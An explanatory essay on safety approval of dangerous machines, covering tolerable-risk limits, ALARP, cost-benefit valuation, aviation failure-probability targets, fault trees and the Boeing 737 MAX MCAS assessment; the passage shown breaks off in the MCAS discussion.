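# How regulators approve machines that can kill: predictability, documented failure and machine learning

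## What approval of a deadly machine means

Safety approval is the decision to allow the use of a machine that can kill people. Airliners, heart implants, cars, nuclear reactors and missiles all go through some version of it. The people who grant approval know that some of these machines will kill someone, and they decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable for a stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices. Its guidance for reviewers, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), says that the safety of a device is never completely certain.

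A machine can be called safe and still carry some risk. ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish international engineering standards, define safety in *Safety aspects* (2014) as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context under the current values of society. They expect the public to take the word "safe" as a promise of no danger, so they advise against using it as a label and recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, adds in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that the limit depends on the setting, so the same aircraft faces different limits in commercial and military service. The judgement can also change over time, since a device that wins FDA approval as the only treatment for a disease may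 look worse once other treatments exist.

Engineers now build machine-learning components into machines that can kill. The behaviour of these components comes from fitting to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Regulators developed their approval methods before such components were common.

### The terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to death or injury, such as unwanted wheel braking while an airliner is gathering speed for take-off. It is a hazard even if nobody is hurt. A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or function stops doing what it should. Several failure modes can lead to the same hazard. In this example, a hydraulic valve could stick open, or a sensor could wrongly indicate that the aircraft has landed.

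Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. According to ISO/IEC, the probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the brakes, these factors are the number of take-offs, how often the brakes come on by themselves, and the crew's chance of stopping before the runway ends. A designer can work on any of them, for instance by adding a second valve or a cockpit warning. The risk that remains after all protective measures is called the residual risk, and the approver accepts or refuses it.

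An approver needs assurance, which is the evidence and argument that give justified confidence in a system's safety. Assurance differs from safety itself, because an aircraft might be very unlikely to crash without anyone having the evidence to show it. Regulators should not approve such an aircraft. In some fields the applicant presents the assurance as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) calls for an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The Ministry uses the term counter-evidence for findings that could refute a claim in the case. The stated setting matters as much as the argument, because a safety case for a vehicle on dry motorways gives no support for using the same vehicle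 on an icy mountain road.

### Forms of approval

Regulators approve aircraft through *type certification*. The authority approves a design once, before sale, and the approval covers every aircraft that the manufacturer builds to it. In the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way of meeting the FAA's rule on aircraft equipment. The applicant has to give convincing evidence that no catastrophic failure condition will occur in the whole service life of the type. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The conclusion that none will occur holds only if the factory keeps to the approved design and the airlines keep to the approved operating and maintenance procedures. Europe uses a related method for cars, in which a national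 authority approves a vehicle type against technical requirements and the maker then certifies that each car conforms to the type.

In the United States, medical devices in the highest risk class, Class III, go through *premarket review*, which means the maker may not sell them until the FDA has approved them. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes Class III devices as those that sustain life, matter greatly in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Classification Procedures*, there is reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks. In weighing probable risks, the FDA generally counts those supported by scientific evidence and leaves out theoretical ones. It can also approve a device on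 condition that the maker continues to collect data after sale.

American cars need no approval before sale. Under *self-certification*, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal standards, which set minimum performance for parts such as brakes, tyres and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues no certificates, though it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. If a product violates the standards, NHTSA may order or encourage the manufacturer to recall it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, and the manufacturer must notify owners of a safety defect and provide a remedy. The legal test is still acceptable risk, since the statute that NHTSA enforces refers to protecting the public against "unreasonable risk", but the government applies that test late. According to the National Academies, the FAA generally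 joins the development of a safety system early, while NHTSA more often joins near the end. Their committee wants regulators in general to rely less on investigation after accidents and more on proof beforehand.

Nuclear sites operate under *licensing on a safety case*. In Britain a reactor's operator needs a site licence, whose conditions require the operator to produce a safety case and review it periodically. In the safety case, the operator argues that the plant is acceptably safe. The regulator challenges the weak parts of that argument rather than prescribing a design. British military procurement works in a similar way. A contractor may write the safety case, but only an "accountable person", somebody with the authority to make executive decisions on safety, may judge that the risk is tolerable.

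Weapons also need a *legal review*. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. Because weapons are meant to harm their targets, the usual safety vocabulary fits them badly. The UK Ministry of Defence defines an accident as an event that causes *unintended* harm, so its safety standard covers risks such as the death of a crew member, while other rules govern whether an attack is lawful.

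### Three senses of predictability

All these procedures call for some prediction about the machine, and "predictable" can mean at least three things in them.

Aggregate predictability means knowing how often a system will fail across many uses, without knowing when or why. For example, if a drug is known to kill one patient in 50,000, doctors may be unable to tell which patient will die, but a regulator can expect about twenty deaths per million patients. Approvers want this rate so that they can weigh those deaths against the lives the drug saves. Aviation has a similar measure, which the FAA calls the average probability per flight hour. It is the number of times engineers expect a failure condition to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Three expected occurrences in 30 million hours would give one in ten million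 per hour. For airline travel as a whole, the National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights on jet aircraft in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The figure doesn't show what would cause the accident, and it supports a forecast only as far as later flying resembles flying in 2022.

Failure-mode predictability means knowing in advance the ways a system can fail and what follows from each. For example, when the current through a household fuse is too high, the metal strip inside melts and breaks the circuit. If the strip breaks from age, the circuit also opens and the current stops. An electrician who doesn't know when a fuse will fail still knows that the circuit will be open afterwards, and can therefore put the lights and the freezer on separate fuses. Aircraft designers deliberately aim for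 the same property. One technique the FAA recommends is a "designed failure path", which directs the effects of a failure so as to limit the damage.

Approvers want this knowledge because protection and warnings depend on it. ISO/IEC give first priority to changing the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then to adding guards, and then to informing the user, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. Each measure has to address a known problem. A guard has to go in a particular place, and a checklist for pilots has to begin from a failure that the crew can recognise. The US Congress addressed this last point in a 2020 act, passed after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA revised its circular partly to emphasise that applicants should document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

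This kind of knowledge is always incomplete, however careful people are. ISO and IEC describe "safe" as a state of protection from recognised hazards, so the description doesn't cover hazards that nobody has recognised. The UK Ministry of Defence requires contractors who use new technology to consider failure modes that nobody has seen before. This is sensible, but it is hard to know when a contractor has met the requirement.

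Behavioural predictability means being able to say what a system will do in a given situation. An autopilot is deterministic if it moves the control surfaces in the same way whenever the airspeed, altitude and its internal state are the same. Determinism helps prediction a great deal, because a test pilot can try a manoeuvre today and rely on the result tomorrow, and an investigator can reproduce what the autopilot did before a crash. But someone must also have tested or calculated the response to the situation, so a deterministic program with a vast number of possible inputs can still surprise its makers.

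Approvers care about a machine's behaviour largely because it bears on who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the manual correctly describes what the autopilot will do, the manufacturer can hold a pilot to it, but the pilot has a defence if the autopilot departs from the manual. The British military standard applies this idea to whole systems by requiring contractors to record what other organisations are entitled to assume about what they deliver. Designers must also predict users' behaviour, up to a point. ISO/IEC require them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". A manufacturer who could have foreseen that children would climb on a machine therefore cannot put all the blame on the children.

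A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A torch that burns out its bulb every few months fails often, but always by going dark. A control program might run a pump correctly for ten years and then drive it backwards when it receives a combination of inputs that no one had imagined. The torch fails more often, but its owner can prepare by carrying a spare. An autopilot with perfectly repeatable behaviour may still be unsafe, because it may push the nose down each time a faulty sensor gives it the same false reading.

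Regulators meet these mixed cases in practice. The FDA works through a hypothetical one, an implant for a severe chronic condition in patients whom no other treatment has helped. Every trial participant receives the implant, but the investigators switch it on in only half of them. The results suggest that a patient has a 75% chance of a substantial benefit, while the surgery carries a 1% chance of death. The agency can name some of the ways the implant may fail, such as fracture or a bad reaction in the body, but it cannot tell how the implant improved symptoms, which patients will benefit, or whether the benefit lasts beyond the one-year study. It would probably still approve the device, perhaps limiting its use to specially trained surgeons, mostly because of the rates of benefit and death, but also because the patients have few alternatives and most are willing to take the risk.

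The FAA regulates certain single brake failures on aircraft by limiting their effect, without requiring anyone to know how often they happen. A brake can fail in such varied circumstances that the agency considers the frequency and outcome impossible to determine in any structured way. It therefore exempts these failures from its general rule on equipment failures and relies on another rule, under which no such failure may more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. The agency's fail-safe principle also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail during any one flight, however improbable that is, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic.

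Approvers can therefore use one kind of knowledge to make up for the lack of another, within limits that vary by field. If a machine contains a learned component, the approver has to ask which sense of predictability the field's regulator requires and which senses the component can meet.

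## Deciding how much risk of death to accept

Regulators need a limit on acceptable risk before they can use evidence about a machine to decide whether to approve it. Engineers may calculate that a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year, but a regulator must still decide whether that is safe enough. Under British law, the decision depends mainly on what more the owner could reasonably do to reduce the risk. American reactor regulators and aircraft authorities start from a numerical limit, which they chose by comparing the machine with risks that people already faced.

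### As low as reasonably practicable

The British rule comes from coal mining. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of underground roads secure, unless this was not "reasonably practicable". After part of a road collapsed and killed a miner, the Court of Appeal interpreted the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith held that it was narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows. The legal-advice charity CASCAIDr (2017) notes in its summary of the case that the owner bears the burden of proof.

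Engineers now shorten the rule to ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies it well beyond mines. Under HSE's guidance to inspectors, a company's ability to pay is irrelevant, so a struggling firm must take the same precautions as a rich one. If several options pass the cost test, the company must take the one that leaves the least risk. Inspectors seldom need to calculate anything, because for most everyday hazards they can compare the company's precautions with established good practice. An old plant may lawfully remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding a Safety feature such as a second containment wall to an existing plant may cost far more than including it in a new design.

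ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous process could satisfy it if every further precaution were extremely expensive. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) therefore adds limits on a person's yearly risk of death. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who bear the risk for the sake of society. HSE normally treats a risk above these limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. A risk between the upper and lower limits is tolerable, provided the owner has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

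The bands are wide. If 10,000 workers all faced the upper limit, about ten would die each year. Among 10,000 neighbours, about one would die each year at the public limit and about one a century at the broadly acceptable level. HSE defends the lowest figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime, and by noting that electricity carries a risk of around one in a million a year and saves many more people than it kills. HSE based the upper limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and admits that these limits "rarely bite". Most industries do much better, and public concern usually makes a risk unacceptable before it reaches the limit.

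HSE treats accidents that kill many people separately, because it believes society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE took that limit from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those installations just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament.

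HSE applies a stricter test to new housing near a chemical plant, because refusing permission for houses costs much less than altering a plant that already has neighbours. It generally advises against a significant development where a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million per year, a tenth of the public limit.

### Putting a price on a precaution

To compare a precaution's cost with its benefits, an analyst needs a money value for preventing a death. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay £13 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay £1.3 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. It applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people, and doesn't measure what anyone would or should pay to rescue a known person.

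HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts the value at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, including human costs, lost output and medical costs, and doubles it for deaths from cancer. The checklist works through the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion. The explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The expected number of deaths over the plant's life is:

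20 × (1 / 100,000) × 25 = 0.005

Multiplying by £1,336,800 gives £6,684. The same calculation for the injuries adds about £2,600, so removing the risk altogether is worth £9,283. HSE then multiplies this benefit by a *disproportion factor* to find the cost above which a safety measure would be grossly disproportionate. It considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. A factor of 10 has the same effect as valuing each death at over £13 million, and the company would have to buy a £50,000 safety system that an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject.

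The explosion rate is an estimate, and HSE warns that inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the estimate is right, a £200,000 system that would remove the risk costs about 21 times the benefit, which would appear to justify refusing it. If the true rate is three times the estimate, the system costs only about seven times the benefit and the company should buy it. HSE would not find a refusal compelling unless the company had already used cautious figures. It also doesn't allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to excuse a company from good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective.

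No court has said how large the factor should be. HSE has no formula either, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures it submitted to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

The principle of gross disproportion is itself now in doubt. In 2011 Lord Mance, a judge in the UK's highest court, called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, though lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a taskforce set up by the government recommended replacing the test with one of proportionality. Under the proposed law, a regulator would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost of a precaution and whether the precaution would prevent a desirable activity.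 The taskforce also wanted the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, because this is a judgement about what society values and it had been left to regulators. In *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects the proposed test to affect safety law well outside the nuclear industry.

In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an expert panel would review how the industry interprets the tolerability bands, and that they would clarify proportionality for nuclear work. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which might keep the phrase while changing its effect. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the expected completion date for the whole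 programme. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down the safety risks.

### Goals for American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different approach in its 1986 policy statement on safety goals. The NRC said that living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to a person's life and health, and it set numerical limits for that risk. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

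Ordinary accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal for prompt deaths is 5 in 10 million. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, so the goal for cancer deaths is 2 in a million. Both goals are close to the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable, and far below its limit for the public. But they are meant for judging regulation as a whole, and a plant does not break the law by missing one.

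Deaths around a reactor are hard to calculate because an analyst has to follow an accident from the first broken pipe through the melting fuel and the escape of radioactive material, and then estimate the weather and how quickly people would leave. The NRC's staff therefore came to use surrogates, which are figures for earlier stages of the accident. The usual ones are a frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a frequency of large early release below 1 in 100,000. A release is early if it happens before the neighbours can get away. If large early releases occur once in 100,000 years, the goal for prompt deaths is met as long as each release has less than a 1 in 20 chance of killing a given neighbour.

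A surrogate is useful only while its link to the original goal holds. The core-damage figure assumes solid fuel that can overheat and melt, but some newer reactor designs dissolve their fuel in liquid salt. In March 2026 the NRC adopted a framework meant to cover any reactor technology (NRC, *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule*, 2026). While the NRC was drafting it, White (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* that a key question was how the agency could efficiently meet its legal standard of "reasonable assurance".

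### One in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft designers work to a much smaller number. For each catastrophic failure condition, the average probability must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's circular on system design explains where this comes from, and the steps are simple:

1. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, from all causes.
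2. The aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. The authorities decided that new designs should do no worse.
3. Nobody can add up the risk from all systems until the design is almost complete, so designers needed a limit that they could apply to one failure condition at a time. The authorities assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions.
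4. Dividing one in ten million equally among a hundred conditions gives one in a billion for each.

The accident rate came from experience, but the figure of a hundred failure conditions was an assumption that nobody had checked by counting. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each occurring at the maximum permitted rate, its systems would cause one catastrophe per million flight hours, as many as older aircraft suffered from all causes. Dividing the risk equally among the conditions is also a convenience, since some are much easier to prevent than others.

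Less serious failures may happen more often. The permitted probability rises by a factor of a hundred with each step down in severity:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their tasks reliably, possible serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
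| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The scale lets designers put their effort where failure would do most harm, such as preventing a jammed elevator rather than a broken reading light. But the catastrophic class isn't subdivided, so the same limit applies to an aircraft with 50 seats and one with 500.

The limit looks less strict over the life of a fleet. A thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will fly 60 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, the expected number of occurrences of any one condition is 0.06, which is why engineers can say they do not expect it to happen. But if all hundred conditions were at the limit, the fleet would suffer about six catastrophes. Designers avoid this result only if most conditions are much less likely than the rule allows.

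### Objections to numerical limits

Many people object to such figures because they permit deaths. A regulator who sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 knows that, among enough people, someone who never agreed to the risk will die from it. Killing a known person to save money would be a crime, and it isn't obvious why it should be better when the victim is unknown.

The usual reply is that every alternative also involves deaths. A country that refused all risk from electricity would lose the lighting, heating and life-support machines that make it safer on balance. Before anyone knows who the victim will be, each person has reason to accept a very small risk in return for those benefits. This defence is weaker if the company learns that one particular worker is in danger, because that worker no longer has the same reason to accept the risk. HSE concedes part of the objection. It calls a risk "tolerable"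 when society as a whole is willing to live with it for the sake of its benefits, and it states that not everyone will agree to have the risk imposed on them.

Regulators' decisions can imply a value even when they refuse to state one. Fingleton cites HS2, a British high-speed railway, whose builders had to spend £100 million on a tunnel to protect about 300 rare bats. That implies a value of more than £300,000 per bat, around a sixth of the Treasury's figure for a human life. Nobody had defended that value in public. The example is a good argument for stating some number openly, though it doesn't show that the present numbers are right.

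A related complaint is that the people who bear a risk may not benefit from it. The patient in the FDA's implant example accepted a chance of death but also stood to gain, while a family living beside a chemical plant may gain nothing. An average can hide this, because a plant may be very safe for the country as a whole but dangerous for one street. Regulators have rules that limit how unequal the burden can be, though the rules do not compensate the people who bear it. One such rule is a limit on the risk to any individual. HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always in the house nearest the plant. Its limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, who are paid. HSE also counts risk that a precaution moves elsewhere. If a factory protects its staff by blowing fumes into the street, the harm to passers-by reduces the precaution's benefit.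 HSE values all lives at the same average figure, so a precaution is worth as much in a poor district as in a rich one.

People also seem to accept much less risk from machines and industries than from their own choices. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics in 1969 that the public accepts about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as electricity supply. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly in 1978 and found that many considered existing risks too high. This suggests that putting up with a risk is poor evidence of accepting it. They too found that people wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks.

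Some critics call this attitude irrational, since the victims die either way, and money spent on making a very safe reactor safer might save more people on the roads. But there are reasons for some difference. A driver can slow down in the rain, while a passenger in an automated car depends on the manufacturer's decisions. The manufacturer also profits from the risk, and a single flaw may affect every car it has sold. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts in its official account of nuclear risk for the general public that some industrial hazards are more readily tolerated than others. These reasons could support a tenfold difference, like the one between HSE's limits for workers and the public, but it is much harder to see how they could support a thousandfold one. The dispute matters for automated cars because their developers like to compare them with human drivers.

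The last objection is a practical one, that setting a target may seem pointless because no manufacturer can show by test flights that a design meets it. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take over three centuries to fly that many hours.

Engineers reply that they use the number as a budget for design. They can measure how often an ordinary part fails. A control channel that fails once in 100,000 hours falls far short of the target on its own, so the designer has to add another. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, which meets the target. This result depends heavily on independence. If a common-cause failure, a single event that disables both channels, happens once in a million hours, the true figure is about one in a million, a thousand times worse than the limit.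 The target is therefore useful for exposing a design with too few protections, but meeting it on paper is weak evidence of the actual accident rate. Software has no comparable record of parts wearing out, so even the starting figures are disputed.

In the British nuclear industry, the complaint is that a number has had too much influence. Regulators there assume that each sievert of radiation adds a 5% risk of fatal cancer, however small the dose. On that assumption, the legal limit for workers of 20 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the same as HSE's upper limit. HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million corresponds to a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ONR uses as its objective for people living outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from nature and medicine, and a single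 transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

Fingleton concludes that the objective is far too strict. Defenders answer that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for improvements, and that the assumption about small doses, though uncertain, is the best available tool for protecting the public. But companies often treat the objective as a requirement, because arguing with a regulator can cost more than complying. During the approval of one reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that, by Fingleton's account, cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The problem may extend beyond reactors. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the use of such targets in industry more widely. ONR is revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases, and the final version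 is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

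## Listing the ways it can fail

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, so an aircraft maker has to list those conditions before it can calculate their probabilities. The FAA's circular on system design describes the usual method, in which engineers start with what the aircraft has to do and only later consider which parts could break.

### Starting from functions

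The first document is the *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers take each function of the aircraft, such as braking the wheels, and write down what would happen if it stopped working, worked badly or came on at the wrong time. They often do this before anyone has chosen the valves or computers, because brakes that come on during take-off are dangerous whatever the cause. They also consider what happens if functions fail together. An aircraft that loses its wheel brakes can still slow down by reversing thrust, so losing both is much worse than losing either.

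Engineers then assign each failure condition a severity class, from minor to catastrophic. They must account for circumstances that would make it worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, and those that would make it milder, such as a backup system or a pilot who notices and corrects the problem.

The severity class determines both the permitted probability of a failure condition and how closely it must be examined. For a major failure condition in a familiar design, the FAA usually accepts a design review and a good service record. A hazardous or catastrophic condition normally requires a detailed quantitative analysis. If engineers choose too low a class, all the later work will be less rigorous than it should be.

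### One line of a failure table

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) goes in the opposite direction. Engineers start with a part, list its failure modes and follow the effects of each one upwards to the whole aircraft. They record the results in a long table. An invented line for the wheel brakes might contain these entries:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Hydraulic valve that lets pressure into the wheel brakes |
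| Failure mode | Sticks open |
| Effect on the brakes | Brakes come on without a command |
| Effect on the aircraft | Aircraft slows during take-off and may run off the runway |
| Severity | Hazardous |
| Estimated rate | 1 in a million per flight hour |
| Warning to the crew | Brake-pressure light |
| Crew action | Abandon the take-off if there is room to stop |
| Maintenance | Test the valve every 500 flight hours |

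The estimated rate is ten times the limit for a hazardous condition, so the designer must change the brakes. One remedy is a second valve in the same pipe, so that both must stick open before the brakes come on by themselves.

Pilots and mechanics use the last three entries without seeing the table. The warning becomes a light in the cockpit, the crew action becomes a procedure in the approved flight manual, and the test becomes a maintenance task with a fixed interval. The maker can also use the analysis to propose which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs, and for how many flights.

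Some maintenance tasks are essential to the safety argument. In January 2000, 88 people died on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 after a screw mechanism that moved part of the tail wore out for lack of lubrication. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the rule on aircraft equipment, requires makers to identify the tasks that prevent such failures and list them among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. The safety argument also depends on warnings. If a warning light fails, pilots may not know they need to act, so the FAA treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition and classifies it as major unless the applicant can show otherwise.

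An FMEA can rarely cover every failure. A modern microchip has too many elements for engineers to examine individually, so they list the ways its function can fail instead. To be cautious, they may also assume that every failure of the chip leads to the condition they are worried about. Even for simpler parts, they typically record only the dominant failure modes. The FAA gives the example of a wire that short-circuits intermittently in a way its monitor doesn't detect. An engineer could easily omit that failure from a table that lists only "signal lost" for the wire.

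### Working a fault tree

A *fault tree* helps engineers find such omissions because it starts from the disaster. They write one failure condition at the top and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it. They join events with an AND gate if all of them must happen and an OR gate if any one is enough. Many of the events at the bottom, and their rates, come from the FMEA.

Take the earlier example of two control channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and suppose that either can fly the aircraft alone. The top event is the loss of both during a one-hour flight. If the channels fail independently, the engineer joins them with an AND gate and multiplies:

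(1 / 100,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 10,000,000,000

One in ten billion is ten times better than the target. Now suppose that 1% of channel failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire in the bay where both computers sit. The tree needs another branch under an OR gate:

0.01 × (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 10,000,000

The total is now about one in ten million, a hundred times the target. Nearly all of it comes from the new branch. Because failure data is imprecise, the FAA accepts results up to about three times the target, but this one is far above that.

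Adding a third channel would not help if the fire destroyed it too. Making each channel ten times more reliable would make the system only ten times more reliable, even if the share of common-cause failures stayed at 1%. To meet the target with the original channels, the designer has to cut that share to about one failure in 10,000.

Engineers would find it very hard to show by testing that the share is so low. They would need to observe at least 10,000 failures, which at one failure per 100,000 hours would take a billion hours of running. The claim of independence is therefore about as hard to test as the original target. Airlines' repair records can support the failure rate claimed for a single channel, but the claim of independence rests mostly on argument, so a sceptical reviewer should challenge it first.

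### Shared causes and hidden failures

Aircraft makers look for shared causes in several ways. In a *zonal analysis*, engineers go through the aircraft area by area, checking whether a leak or a loose cable in one system could damage its neighbours. In a *particular risk analysis*, they take an event such as a bird strike or a burst tyre and trace everything it could hit. In a *common mode analysis*, they look for causes that could affect several channels at once, such as an error in the specification, a badly trained mechanic or a fault in software that the channels share. The FAA's list of possible common causes also includes a sensor that sends data to more than one system.

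The applicant must show that the failures in a set are independent, or the set counts as a single failure. Bombardier, a Canadian aircraft maker, objected that this was ambiguous and proposed defining a single failure as one occurrence that affects one part. The FAA refused because it wanted applicants to treat a shared failure of several parts as a single failure.

Hidden failures also raise the risk of losing both channels. Suppose the second channel is a standby that gives no sign when it fails, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that it has failed. The main channel still fails once in 100,000 hours, so the risk of losing both is about one in ten million per hour, again a hundred times too high. Testing every ten hours would reduce the risk to one in a billion. Airlines don't want a workshop visit every ten hours, so the designer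 would do better to make the standby test itself whenever the crew switch on the power.

Under its older rules, the FAA could approve an aircraft in which one hidden failure left it a single failure away from disaster. Such a pair of failures caused the loss of Lauda Air Flight 004. The FAA then required a third lock on the thrust reverser, the device that turns an engine's thrust forwards, so that the same accident would take three failures. The FAA's 2024 rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such pairs of failures where practical. Where it isn't practical, the rule limits the chance that the hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster once it is present to about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

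### No single failure

The rule for catastrophic failure conditions limits their probability. It also requires, under the fail-safe principle, that none of them result from a single failure, however improbable. A design violates this requirement if one broken bolt would destroy the aircraft, even if the maker calculates that the bolt will break once in a trillion hours.

A second path for the load protects passengers if the bolt breaks, and also if the maker has made a mistake. The calculated risk from the bolt is a thousand times below the target, but the calculation could be wrong, because the maker may have misjudged the load or received a bad batch of steel. The FAA allows an exception if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure simply would not happen, and it forbids using probabilities to argue for one. It also refuses to accept a low calculated probability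 as proof if experience shows that the failure can occur.

In 1970, the FAA accidentally deleted the single-failure requirement from its general rule on equipment. Manufacturers kept following it, and the separate rule on flight controls stated it. The agency restored it to the general rule in 2024.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing went through these steps with the 737 MAX and still missed the danger. It gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s. In tests and analysis, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. It made some aerodynamic changes and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at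 the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the angle still seemed too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed their work in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It reported that Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", meaning it might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control. When Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 to work at lower speeds as well, it repeated the assessment and kept the same class.

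That class depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement, pull back on the controls, correct the stabiliser at once and follow a memorised procedure if the stabiliser kept moving. The procedure was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor with two *cutout switches* and move the stabiliser by hand. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

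The severity rating also affected the design. MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a function rated "major" could depend on one sensor. If Boeing had rated the condition catastrophic, the ban would have ruled out this design.

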